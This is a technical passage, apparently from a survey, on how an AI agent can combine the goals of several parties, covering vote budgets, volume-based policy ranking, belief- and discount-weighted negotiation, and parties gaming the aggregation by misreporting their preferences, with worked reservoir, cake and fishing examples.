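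After 300 rounds of 200 steps, the agent chose all four destinations about equally often. Each party's votes went mainly to its own delivery point. When Shelton removed one party, the policy adjusted without further training.

A short calculation explains the equal split. If every trip takes the same time, a party's delivery rate is the share of trips that go to the loading point multiplied by the share that go to its own point. A vote for loading helps all three parties but uses up only one party's budget, so at the equilibrium each party gives loading a quarter of its votes. Each then receives 0.25 × 0.25, or about 63 deliveries per 1,000 trips. If they all gave loading half their votes, each would receive 0.5 × 0.167, or about 83 per 1,000. The equilibrium is therefore not Pareto-optimal, for much the same reason that the two villages overfished their pond.

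In the one-way door problem, an agent moves through a corridor with a junction in the middle and a one-way door at each end. After going through a door, it has to return to the junction by a lower path. One party rewards it for going through the left door and the other for going through the right. One move in ten goes the wrong way. After 1,000 rounds of 100 steps, both parties had put most of their effort into the junction, because they both considered it important and disagreed about it. The agent picked a direction there at random and then went quickly round the loop on that side.

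Adding the rewards fails here because a lap of either loop earns the same total. The agent settles on one loop and has no incentive to try the other, so one party gets almost nothing. Averaging the two ideal policies without letting the parties concentrate their votes also fails. One party would want to go left everywhere in the corridor and the other would want to go right, so the agent would change direction at random and spend most of its time near the junction.

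Shelton thought the method's main weakness was the estimate in step 2, which suits problems where each party has a single best policy. His thesis, *Importance Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Objectives* (2001), instead estimates returns by reweighting records of past policies, and applies the method to automated trading.

### Whether a party can gain by lying

Shelton argues that no party could do better by "lying" about its reward function, because the algorithm gives each party its best votes. But a Nash equilibrium only guarantees that a party can't gain by changing its votes while the others' votes stay the same. If a party states a different reward function, the algorithm recomputes everyone's votes, so the guarantee doesn't cover lying.

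His own delivery problem is a counterexample. Suppose the left-hand party rewards every visit to its delivery point, whether or not the agent brings cargo. The algorithm then treats this party as indifferent to loading and puts all its votes on the left-hand point. The other two parties still need cargo, so they raise their votes for loading from a quarter to a third.

| | Trips to load | Trips to left | Trips to each other point | Deliveries per 1,000 trips (left, each other) |
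|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 25% | 25% | 25% | 63, 63 |
| Left misreports | 22% | 33% | 22% | 74, 49 |

The left-hand party gains at the other two parties' expense by misleading the agent that votes for it. If the others had kept their old votes, the left-hand party would have received only 56 and been worse off for lying. The vote budget stops a party from gaining control by inflating its numbers, but a party can still gain by misdescribing what it wants.

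### Ranking policies by volume

*Policy Aggregation*, by Alamdari and colleagues, applies voting to whole policies. This is difficult because there are so many policies to vote on. An AI with 243 states and 6 actions has 6²⁴³ policies, not counting those that choose actions at random.

The solution is to measure policies by volume instead of counting them. A policy determines the share of time the agent spends on each combination of state and action. These shares can't be negative, they add up to 1, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it. All the lists of shares that meet these conditions form a flat-sided solid, usually in many dimensions, called the occupancy polytope. Each point in it represents a policy. The probability that the policy chooses an action in a given state is the time spent on that action in that state divided by the total time spent in the state.

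A party's return is the sum of each share multiplied by the party's reward for that combination. Policies that give the party the same return therefore lie on a flat slice through the solid. A policy's rank for that party is the fraction of the solid's volume on the worse side of the policy's slice. If the rank is 70%, a policy picked at random from the solid has a 70% chance of being no better for the party than this one.

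Suppose only the farm and the town use the reservoir, and the sluice can serve only one of their canals each season. As before, the farm gains 24 in a season when it gets all the water it can use, and the town gains 12. With one state and two actions, the solid is just a line from "always the town" to "always the farm".

| Seasons given to the farm | Farm's average return | Farm's rank | Town's average return | Town's rank |
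|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 75% | 18 | 75% | 3 | 25% |
| 50% | 12 | 50% | 6 | 50% |
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 12 | 100% |

If the town tripled its numbers, a plain sum would switch from always serving the farm to always serving the town, but the ranks in the table would stay the same.

### Vetoes, quantiles, approvals and Borda scores

The **proportional veto core**, which the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981, gives every group of parties a veto in proportion to its size. A group with 60% of the parties can block a policy if all its members prefer the same region of the solid to it, and that region makes up 40% of the volume plus a small margin ε. A policy is in the core if no group can block it. To find one, the algorithm lets each of the n parties in turn cut away its least favourite part of what remains, about 1/n of the original volume each time. It then picks the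 policy with the highest total return from the sliver left over. In the canal example, each party cuts away half the line, leaving only policies very close to alternate seasons.

A policy is **q-quantile fair** if every party gives it a rank of at least q. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a policy with q of at least 1/e, about 37%, always exists, however many parties there are and whatever they want. Their proof uses the policy at the solid's centre of gravity. By a theorem of Branko Grünbaum, any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, so every party gives that policy a rank of at least 1/e.

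The exact guarantee is ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ−1), where ℓ is the number of states times the number of actions. In the canal example ℓ is 2, which gives the 50% in the table. No better guarantee is possible in general, because with one state and ℓ parties who each want a different action, no policy does better than the centre. In most problems some policy does better, since the centre does not depend on what the parties want. The algorithm therefore searches for the highest q that some policy achieves.

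Under **approval voting**, a party approves every policy whose rank is at least some threshold α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. Finding the winner is easy when α is at most 1/e, because some policy then has every party's approval. Above 7/8 the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. At α = 1, where each party approves only its very best policies, no known method efficiently finds even a good approximation in every case. Alamdari and colleagues use standard optimisation software, with one yes-or-no variable per party.

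The **Borda rule** adds up each policy's ranks across the parties and picks the policy with the highest total. Alamdari and colleagues suspect that finding this policy is also NP-hard but have not proved it. They show that any q-quantile fair policy achieves at least a fraction q of the best possible Borda total. In the canal example, the ranks always add up to 100%, so every policy ties under the Borda rule and choosing one requires a tie-breaker.

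### Inspecting five warehouses

The researchers tested these rules on an invented inspection problem. Each of five warehouses is normal, risky or suffering an incident, which makes 3⁵ = 243 states. The AI can inspect one warehouse at a time, which returns it to normal, while the others may get worse. Each party loses points when incidents happen at the warehouses it cares about. The researchers multiplied each party's penalties by a different random number, so the parties' scales did not match. They estimated ranks from 500,000 random policies.

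The table shows averages over 10 versions of the problem, after rescaling each party's return to run from 0 to 1. The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when all parties do equally well. Nash welfare here is the geometric mean of the returns, so higher is better.

| Rule | Gini, 5 parties with one warehouse each | Nash welfare | Gini, 10 parties with random sets | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
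| Plain sum | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Worst-off party | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, α = 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Highest quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The sum rule gave one party almost no weight. The worst-off rule also did badly, probably because a party with large penalty numbers looks worst off almost whatever happens. Choosing the highest quantile gave the most equal results, but with 10 parties its Nash welfare was somewhat lower than Borda's.

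The comparison somewhat favors the ranking methods, because a plain sum handles unequal scales badly and Alamdari and colleagues did not test the obvious fix of rescaling the returns before adding them. They did not test the veto core either. Each rule they tested took less than ten minutes to run, but they say that going beyond thousands of parties, states or actions will require better algorithms.

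### The choice of yardstick

Ranking by volume removes the effect of the parties' scales, but it makes the result depend on how the designer describes the actions. Suppose the farm gets a second canal that delivers the same water. There are now three actions, so the solid is a triangle, and two of its corners serve the farm. More of its area lies near the farm's end, which lowers the farm's rank for alternate seasons from 50% to 25% and raises the town's to 75%. To bring both ranks back to 50%, the AI has to give the farm 71% of the seasons rather than half.

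Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, discuss a related problem with equal weighting. Suppose 100 voters must choose a number between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine like only 0, and the other likes only 1. A single point has no length, so a rule based on length may choose a number that nobody likes. As one remedy, they suggest scaling each voter's values to the same total, then giving more weight to options that voters value more. Vetoing an option with a higher total value then takes a larger group. This makes the result depend again on how strong voters' preferences are, and also on how those preferences are scaled.

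Their main subject is choosing a statement that a divided public can accept, from the texts a language model could write. Their algorithm samples some statements, then repeatedly picks a voter at random to strike out the remaining statement they like least, until one is left. The number of samples needed depends on how close the result must be to the veto core, not on the size of the population.

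Chooi and colleagues tested several voting rules with a language model playing 100 voters, giving each rule the preferences of only 20. They scored each winning statement by how much they had to relax the veto condition before nobody could block it, so lower is better. On abortion, a rule that picks from the veto core averaged 0.0008, compared with 0.0108 for Schulze's method, which is based on majority comparisons. Plurality, where each voter names one favourite, averaged 0.0865, worse than the 0.0609 for a random choice. The veto-core rule's advantage is partly built in, since the score measures how far a statement falls outside the veto core.

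*Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) studies a family of veto rules with an adjustable setting that trades majority power against protection for minorities. The proportional veto core is at the end of the range that protects minorities most.

### Equal control and unequal stakes

Equal control ignores how much each party has at stake. In the canal example, the town and the farm would still get the water in alternate seasons even if the town had no other drinking water and the farm had a good well, because the ranks would be the same as before.

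Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) demonstrated a problem with equal control in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, using ethical theories in place of parties. Each theory gets an equal budget of votes, which the designer scales by how plausible the theory seems, and the AI takes the action with the most votes. In their test, a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the AI diverts it towards one person. A utilitarian theory counts every harm, while a deontological theory counts only harm that the AI causes. The more plausible theory won regardless of X, because each theory's whole budget went to the only decision.

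A vote budget works better when it has to last across several decisions. When the AI faced two decisions in a row and the stakes of the second were uncertain, the theories saved votes if little was at stake in the first. The parties in Shelton's one-way door problem similarly concentrated their effort on the junction. But a budget only lets a party show which decisions matter most to it, so a party that considers every decision urgent gets no more control than one that considers them all trivial.

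Defenders of equal control can answer that the AI cannot reliably tell these two parties apart, because it receives only numbers that either could inflate. Someone with outside evidence, such as a regulator who knows about the farm's well, could openly give the town a larger budget.

Vote budgets can also miss a good compromise. In another version of the trolley problem, the AI can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. With X = 10, the theories value the options as follows:

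| | Push | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Apart from minor artefacts, the AI never chose to divert, because each theory put all its votes on its highest-ranked option. Averaging the votes, as Shelton does, would not help. With equal budgets, the AI would be equally likely to push or do nothing. The expected value would be −5.5 under one theory and −2 under the other, and diverting would be better under both.

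Ecoffet and Lehman therefore also tried computing the votes directly from each theory's preferences. Their variance voting divides each theory's preferences by how widely they usually vary across the situations the AI meets, then adds up the results. Decisions with unusually high stakes count for more, and the AI does choose the compromise when the theories are about equally plausible. However, adding an option that both theories reject can change the result. When the researchers added a "doomsday" action worth −300 to the utilitarian theory and −10 to the deontological one, the AI never took it, but became less willing to divert the trolley in the basic problem. The extra option widened the spread of the utilitarian theory's preferences, which weakened its vote on everything else. The method also requires true preferences, and Ecoffet and Lehman note that these are easier to compute for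 a theory than to obtain from people.

A more recent alternative gives control to the most urgent goal. Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, train a separate policy for each goal. At regular intervals the policies bid for control, and the highest bidder chooses the actions until the next auction. Bidding reduces a policy's reward, so a high bid benefits the policy only if being in control gains it more than the bid takes away. As in Shelton's method, goals can be added or removed without retraining. The auction clearly outperformed a single policy trained for all the goals in two Atari games and in a simulated cat shelter, where a robot takes food to cats that may wander off.

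Shabadi and Mallik prove that, under certain conditions, the policy with the most to gain from control wins the auction in any equilibrium where the policies don't randomise their bids. They measure that gain in reward points, so the scale of each party's rewards matters again. If the wetland trust triples its stated rewards, its policy may bid up to three times as much for the water, within the auction's maximum bid.

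## Parties with different beliefs or time horizons

Harsanyi's theorem, which supports adding reward functions with fixed weights, assumes that all the parties assign the same probabilities to events. If they don't, an agent with fixed weights can choose one policy when every party prefers another, even if they all describe their goals honestly.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell give an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. They could instead tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole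 cake if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

*Servant of Many Masters* goes through the possible weights and proves that no fixed weights produce this policy. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. The robot scores an even split at 20, giving Alice the whole cake at 30r, and giving Bob the whole cake at 30(1 − r). If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, it cuts the cake in half whatever the colour. If r is below 1/3, Bob always gets everything, and if r is above 2/3, Alice does. At exactly 1/3, halving the cake ties with giving it all to Bob, and the robot can use the colour to choose between them, but Alice still never gets more than 20. At exactly 2/3, halving ties with giving it all to Alice, and Bob never gets more than 20.

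### Weights that follow the predictions

Desai and colleagues prove that a Pareto-optimal policy has to do two things. It must judge how good an action is for each party using that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that the party's beliefs gave to what the AI has since observed:

weight of party i now = wᵢ × Pᵢ(everything observed so far)

Suppose the farm and the town share the reservoir without the wetland trust, and start with equal weights. The farm gives a 0.9 probability that the coming year will be dry, and the town gives 0.1. The reservoir will hold 12 units either way. Before the year begins, they agree on a plan with two parts: D, how to split the water after a dry year, and W, how to split it after a wet one. F stands for the farm's return and T for the town's. A Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the two parties'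 expected returns, each calculated from that party's own beliefs. With equal weights, the sum is

[0.9 F(D) + 0.1 F(W)] + [0.1 T(D) + 0.9 T(W)]

Putting the dry-year terms together gives

[0.9 F(D) + 0.1 T(D)] + [0.1 F(W) + 0.9 T(W)]

The AI can choose D and W separately, so after a dry year it should maximise 0.9 F + 0.1 T, which weights the farm over the town by 9 to 1. If each party repeats its prediction for the next year and that year is also dry, the ratio becomes 81 to 1. If that year is wet instead, the weights become equal again.

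This works like a bet. The farm thinks it has a 90% chance of ending the year with 90% of the total weight and a 10% chance of ending with 10%, so it expects 82% on average. The town also expects 82%. After a dry year, a unit of water is worth 9 × 3 = 27 to the AI on the farm and 1 × 2 = 2 in the town, so the farm gets 8 units and the town gets 4. After a wet year, the values are 3 and 18, and each gets 6 units. Under this plan, the farm expects a return of 23.4 and the town expects 11.6. A fixed split of 7 units to the farm and 5 to the town would give them only 21 and 10.

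If the parties hold the same beliefs, they always assign the same probability to what happens, so their relative weights never change. Harsanyi's weighted sum is this special case.

### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues tested the rule in a small grid world called FrozenLake. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed every move would work as intended. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ground was slippery, so a move would fail 20% of the time. The agent could always see where it was, but did not know which party was right about the ground.

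When every move worked, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Each success multiplied the weight of the party that expected slips by 0.8, so eight of them cut it to about 17% of its starting value, while the other party's weight stayed the same. In a slippery world, the agent's first move failed. The party that expected no slips had given this a probability of zero, so its weight dropped to zero permanently, and the agent went to goal 2.

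The researchers also examined when the losing party would notice, since it might then want to end the arrangement. At each point along the two routes, they ran 100 simulations based on the losing party's beliefs. In the world without slips, the party that wanted goal 2 expected to do well until the agent turned, when its expectations fell sharply. In the slippery world, the other party knew after one move that it would get nothing.

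These runs illustrate the theorem but add little evidence about how it would work in practice. Reviewers of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) asked for more varied experiments, including some where the agent can't see its full situation, a case the theory covers. One also pointed out that the agent isn't really doing reinforcement learning, because it calculates its policy from the parties' models instead of learning by trial and error.

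### Bad forecasts and lost influence

A party that predicts badly loses influence over the AI's goals, even though a wrong forecast about rain doesn't reduce its need for water. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, agrees that this is somewhat counterintuitive, but he derives it from Pareto-optimality rather than assuming it. Parties that refuse to let the weights on their goals shift will pass up a deal that they would all prefer at the time of signing.

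One reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto-optimality here, because they often prefer a fair deal to a lopsided one. Critch's reply also applies only to the moment of signing. Once the bet is settled, the loser has a strong incentive to back out. *Servant of Many Masters* makes the benefits conditional on the parties remaining willing to uphold the contract.

Pitis points out a different problem, that the agent may know more than the parties do. If the robot knows that red and green are equally likely, it can calculate that the cake bet is worth 15 to each party on average, compared with 20 for half a cake. Both expect to gain from the bet, but at least one must be wrong, and by the robot's figures both would do better to split the cake. Pitis concludes that someone should try to bring the parties' beliefs together first. This seems right where evidence could settle the question,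 but it helps less when the parties have seen the same evidence and still disagree.

### Misstated and private beliefs

Alice can gain by misstating her beliefs, although another reviewer suggested that the rule discourages cheating because accurate beliefs earn weight. Suppose she and Bob start with equal weights and she claims to think red and green equally likely. If the cake looks red, the weights become 0.5 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, and she gets all of it. If it looks green, they become 0.5 and 0.9, which is still enough to get her half. By her true beliefs, she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, up from 27. Bob, who was honest, expects 18, less than he would get if they halved the cake.

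Critch lists getting parties to report honestly among the unsolved problems. He notes that parties might adjust their stated beliefs to make the AI's decisions look more important to them, or exaggerate how well they would do without a deal.

The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already taken them into account. If the town has snowfall measurements that the farm hasn't seen, the farm should want to see them before it bets on the weather. Critch suggests that a party might give up some weight in exchange for such information. Each party could also state what it would believe given the other's beliefs, and the two could then look for a pair of beliefs consistent with both statements. There may be several such pairs, and he doesn't know how to choose among them. Reviewers added that people may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough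 for the method to work.

Critch's other open problems concern the deal itself and the AI that carries it out:

- The theorem doesn't choose the starting weights. Ignoring one party completely is also Pareto-optimal. A usable method must give each party at least what it could get without a deal.
- Several policies can tie under the same weights, so the parties need a way to aim for a particular pair of returns.
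- The AI will probably have to learn the parties' goals and beliefs, because people find it hard to write them down.
- The model treats the AI as separate from its environment. This fails if someone can copy or simulate it, which might also expose it to extortion.

*Servant of Many Masters* adds that real parties usually keep some control over the AI after they build it, which the model leaves out.

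### Parties that discount the future differently

Parties can agree on every prediction and still disagree about how much the future matters. For example, one party may have a discount factor of 0.5, so a reward loses half its value with each step of delay, while another has a discount factor of 0.9. Pitis proves that no method can in general combine parties with different discount factors into a single reward function that depends only on the present state and action while meeting a few reasonable conditions.

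The conditions include those of Harsanyi's theorem and dynamic consistency, which means that an agent's preferences today about tomorrow must match the preferences it will have tomorrow. The method must also work for any preferences the parties might have, and every party's preferences must be able to affect the result.

A small calculation shows that these conditions conflict. Suppose two plans both start tomorrow and are equally good for the patient party but differ by 1 point for the impatient one. Tomorrow, the agent will value that difference at 1 times the impatient party's weight. Today, the impatient party values the difference at only 0.5, so the agent must also halve its value. The agent's discount factor must therefore be 0.5. But if only the patient party cares which plan the agent follows, the same argument gives a discount factor of 0.9, and the agent can't have both discount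 factors.

Pitis illustrates the problem with a person who can either work or play each day. A day of play brings 0.5 points, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work brings 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.00, playing forever 1.00, and playing today and then working forever 3.20. So the person plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But the choice is the same tomorrow, so the person plays again, and ends up playing every day, which is worth only 1.00.

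The solution resembles the one for beliefs. After each step, the agent multiplies each party's weight by that party's discount factor. If the parties start with equal weights, the impatient party's weight is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 times the patient party's after one step and (0.5/0.9)⁵ ≈ 0.05 times after five. The agent only has to store one extra number for each party. Updating the weights this way keeps the agent on the plan it made at the start, when rewards five steps away mattered very little to the impatient party. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) similarly shows that groups deciding how much to consume and save can stick to their plans if the members' weights change over time.

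### Harvesting a lake

In an invented example, these two parties share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. An AI decides how much each party catches every season, and the remaining fish stock grows by 15% before the next season. Each party's reward is the logarithm of its catch, so doubling a small catch adds as much reward as doubling a large one.

With equal starting weights, the impatient party's weights over all seasons add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 and the patient party's to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, for a total of 12. With logarithmic rewards, the best plan divides the initial stock in proportion to these weights, so each party catches a twelfth of the fish in the first season. The stock left for later seasons grows in the meantime.

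The table compares this plan with an AI that resets the weights to equal every season and plans again. Amounts are in tonnes.

| Seasons elapsed | Impatient party's relative weight | Catch (impatient, patient) | Stock | Catch for each party with resets | Stock with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8.3, 8.3 | 100 | 8.3 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 4.8, 8.6 | 96 | 8.0 | 96 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.5, 9.9 | 100 | 6.7 | 81 |
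| 10 | 0.003 | 0.03, 11.8 | 118 | 5.4 | 65 |
| 20 | 0.00001 | 0.0, 16.6 | 166 | 3.6 | 43 |

When the weights reset to equal each season, the AI always plans to catch a smaller share from the next season on but never does, like the person who keeps putting off work. It takes a sixth of the stock every season, which is more than 15% growth can replace, so the lake slowly runs out of fish.

Resetting also prevents a trade that would benefit both parties. Suppose the impatient party starts with three times the patient party's weight, and the AI lets the weights shift without resetting them. The impatient party catches 18.8 tonnes in the first season and the patient party 6.3. The impatient party's catch then falls quickly, while the patient party's grows and, from the fifth season on, is larger than it would be with resets. At the start, both parties prefer this to resetting when each applies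 its own discount factor.

Jackson and Yariv (2011) proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that when group members share the same stream of consumption but discount it differently, every Pareto-efficient way of combining their preferences is inconsistent over time, unless one member dictates the choice. In their laboratory experiments, three quarters of the people who chose on behalf of others made inconsistent choices that favoured the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.

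### How long an old plan should bind

After five seasons without resets, the impatient party catches half a tonne while the other catches almost ten. The impatient party accepted this when those seasons were far away, but now it cares as much about this season's catch as it once did about the first. If the parties are communities, those fishing now may not be the people who agreed to the plan.

Millner and Heal (2015), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, distinguish time consistency, where a plan that is best today is still best later, from time invariance, where preferences don't depend on the date. A single party with a constant discount factor has both, but a group whose members discount differently has to choose between them. In the lake example, letting the weights shift over time gives time consistency, while resetting them gives time invariance.

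Pitis doesn't think the first generation should decide everything, and proposes a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the agent sets each party's weight to η times its updated weight plus 1 − η times its original weight. With η = 0.9, the impatient party's relative weight would level off at 0.2 instead of falling towards zero. Pitis tried the method on the work-and-play example, with a person who gradually comes to want only occasional play. With η = 0.9, the person played once, worked for 14 steps and then played every tenth step. By the standards of the first day, this was worth 3.105, compared with 3.200 for following the original plan forever and 2.635 for planning afresh at every step. Choosing η still requires a judgement about how much influence earlier preferences should have. Pitis also leaves open whether there is a correct discount factor that everyone should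 use, which would remove the conflict.

An AI that resets its weights could instead foresee the resets and choose a time-consistent plan, meaning one it will have no reason to abandon. This wouldn't help in the lake example, because the AI would still take a sixth of the stock every season. Marin-Solano (2015), in *Group inefficiency in a common property resource game with asymmetric players*, shows that when users of a common resource discount differently, a time-consistent joint plan can even give them a lower total payoff than they would get if cooperation were forbidden. Castañer, Marín Solano and Ribas Marí (2021), in *A time consistent dynamic bargaining procedure in differential games with heterogeneous discounting*, propose a time-consistent way for such users to bargain.

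## Misreporting a private goal to a shared AI

The reservoir results so far assume that the farm, the town and the wetland trust all report their true rows. Under each of the four welfare functions, at least one of them does better by reporting something else.

### A profitable lie under every rule

Under a plain sum, the trust gets nothing if it reports honestly, because it gains the least per unit. If it multiplies its reward function by 10, it appears to gain 10 per unit, compared with 3 for the farm and 2 for the town. The agent then gives the trust all 10 units it can use and sends the last 2 to the farm.

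**Rescaling before summing.** Rescaling cancels any multiplication of a reward function, but the trust can still misstate its limit. If it claims that 5 units would satisfy it, each unit appears to be worth 1/5 = 0.2 to the trust, more than the town's 0.167 or the farm's 0.125. The trust then gets 5 units, the town 6 and the farm 1. The trust would do even better by claiming a limit of 7. Each unit would then appear to be worth 1/7 ≈ 0.143 to it, so it would come after the town but before the farm and get the remaining 6 units.

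**Worst-off party.** This rule favours parties that seem to get little out of their water, so the farm gains by understating. If it claims to gain 1 per unit instead of 3, it appears to need r units to reach a return of r:

r + r/2 + r = 12, so r = 4.8

The farm gets 4.8 units instead of 2.2. If it claimed to gain only a third of a point per unit, it would get all 8 units it can use.

**Product.** The trust claims that it gets no reward from its first 6 units and a reward of z − 6 beyond that. The agent then maximises 3x × 2y × (z − 6). Since x, y and z − 6 add up to 6, the product is largest when each is 2. The trust gets 8 units instead of 4, and the others get 2 each.

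The last column of the table shows the score that each rule is meant to maximise, calculated from the true rows.

| Rule | Who lies | Honest split (farm, town, trust) | Split after the lie | True returns after the lie | True score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Trust | 8, 4, 0 | 2, 0, 10 | 6, 0, 10 | 32, 16 |
| Sum after rescaling | Trust | 6, 6, 0 | 1, 6, 5 | 3, 12, 5 | 1.75, 1.63 |
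| Worst-off party | Farm | 2.2, 3.3, 6.5 | 4.8, 2.4, 4.8 | 14.4, 4.8, 4.8 | 6.5, 4.8 |
| Product | Trust | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 8 | 6, 4, 8 | 384, 192 |

Whoever runs the sluice can't correct for this by discounting every claim, because the plain sum rewards overstatement and the worst-off rule rewards understatement.

Two of these lies are safe even for a party that knows nothing about the others. The trust never gets less water by overstating its gain per unit under the plain sum, and the farm never gets less by understating its gain per unit under the worst-off rule. The other two lies carry some risk. A trust that claims a limit of 5 gets no more than 5, even if the others turn out to need very little. If the farm also claims that fewer than 6 units are useless to it, every split has a product of zero, so the agent has no basis for choosing one.

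### Gibbard's theorem

Allan Gibbard proved in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978) that very few procedures avoid this problem. His theorem is about game forms, which have a finite set of possible outcomes and finitely many players, each with a finite set of strategies. A game form assigns a lottery over the outcomes to every combination of the players' strategies. It is straightforward if every player, whatever its utilities, has a dominant strategy, meaning one that does at least as well as any other no matter what the other players do.

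The theorem applies once each player's strategies are limited to a set that contains a dominant strategy for each of that player's possible utility scales. Any straightforward game form is then a probability mixture, which picks at random, with fixed probabilities, among game forms that are each unilateral or duple. A game form is unilateral if only one player can influence the outcome, and duple if the outcome always comes from a fixed pair.

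Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, had already proved a version for ranked ballots, and gave an example of each exception. In the first, the organiser draws one ballot at random, and its top choice wins. In the second, the organiser draws two options at random, and the voters' ballots decide between them by majority. A voter who prefers x to y but ranks y higher changes the result only if the organiser draws x and y and that ballot tips the outcome to y, which the voter likes less. Both schemes are strategyproof, but the first ignores all ballots except one, and the second may leave out an option that everyone likes best. With at least three options, the only strategyproof schemes that never pick an option everyone ranks below another are mixtures of dictatorships, in which one voter, possibly drawn at random, decides the outcome.

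The version for ranked ballots assumes that voters are never indifferent between options, but a farm with its full 8 units doesn't care who gets the other 4. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), later work found that "weak random dictatorships" are still the only reasonable strategyproof schemes when voters can be indifferent. One strategyproof scheme is to let the parties choose in random order, each from the options that earlier parties left open.

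In the reservoir, random order does fairly well on average. Over the six possible orders, the farm gets an average of 4 units, the town 3 and the trust 5, for returns of 12, 6 and 5. The even split gives returns of 12, 8 and 4. But in every season, random order leaves one of the three parties with no water.

Another way to avoid Gibbard's theorem is to restrict which preferences the parties can have, since the theorem applies to procedures that must work for any preferences. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, 2023) considers cases where one option would beat each of the others in a one-on-one majority vote. Choosing this option is strategyproof if the number of voters is odd. A shared pool seldom has such an option. For any split of the reservoir's water, two of the three parties could both gain by taking some from the third.

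### An AI that learns by watching several people

The strategies in the 1978 theorem can be ballots, numbers in a reward function, or actions that an AI watches to learn what people want. Fickinger and colleagues use the theorem in their work on multi-principal assistance games.

In an ordinary assistance game, a robot helps one person and has to learn that person's reward function. Both try to maximise that person's reward, so the person benefits from teaching the robot well. When the robot serves several people, it tries to maximise a combination of their rewards, usually the sum, while each person tries to maximise only their own. People can then use their teaching to compete for influence over what the robot does.

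Fickinger and colleagues study a version with two phases. First, each person i gives one demonstration, a sequence of T states and actions written τᵢ. The robot then infers what people want and acts for T steps. If g stands for the robot's learning method, person i chooses the demonstration that maximises

E[ Rᵢ( g(τ₁, …, τ_N) ) ]

With finitely many states and actions and a fixed T, the possible demonstrations and the robot's possible later behaviours are also finite in number. The learning method turns each set of demonstrations into a lottery over the robot's behaviour, so it is a game form and Gibbard's theorem applies. Unless the method is one of Gibbard's mixtures, at least one person's best demonstration will sometimes depend on what the others demonstrate.

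### Calculating a misleading demonstration

Fickinger and colleagues show that profitable lies are easy to find for a widely used kind of learning method. If such lies were too hard to find, a procedure could still be safe in practice.

The method describes each situation by a list of features, such as whether the farm's canal is open, and infers how much people value each one. It assumes that people usually choose what they value, with some error. If φ(τ) is the list of feature totals in a demonstration and ω is the list of weights, the probability of the demonstration is proportional to exp(ω · φ(τ)). When the robot picks the weights that make all the demonstrations most likely, its own expected feature totals match their average:

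E[ φ(robot's behaviour) ] = ( φ(τ₁) + … + φ(τ_N) ) / N

A demonstrator can work backwards from this. If person i wants the robot to produce totals Fᵢ, their own demonstration should have totals of

N × Fᵢ − (the sum of everyone else's totals)

It may be impossible to produce exactly these totals, so the demonstrator looks for the demonstration whose totals have the smallest squared distance from them. A computer can solve this least-squares problem in polynomial time, so the time needed doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

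For example, suppose the robot learns how often to open the farm's canal by watching the farm and the trust each run the sluice for 10 days. The farm opens it on 7 days, the number it wants. The trust wants 4 days, but if it opened the canal on 4, the robot would learn the average, 5.5. So the trust calculates 2 × 4 − 7 = 1 and opens the canal on 1 day, and the robot learns 4.

If the farm can respond, it would need to open the canal on 2 × 7 − 1 = 13 days. Only 10 are available, so it opens the canal on all of them. The trust's best reply is then never to open it. The robot learns 5 days, close to the honest result, but the demonstrations no longer show how many days either party wants. For example, a farm that wanted 6 or 9 days would also have demonstrated 10.

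In an earlier version of the paper, Fickinger and colleagues tested the method on a 5 by 6 grid with three features and 40 steps. One person valued the features at 0.9, 1 and 0. This person did best by being honest when the other person valued only the first feature, but when the other person valued only the third, the solver found a misleading path that worked better than being honest.

### Making a lie costly

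A demonstration can matter to the person who gives it, apart from what the robot learns. A farmer who runs the sluice for a season has to live on that season's harvest. Fickinger and colleagues use the term "collegial" for methods that take advantage of this. In their model, person i now maximises

β × Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[ Rᵢ(robot's behaviour) ]

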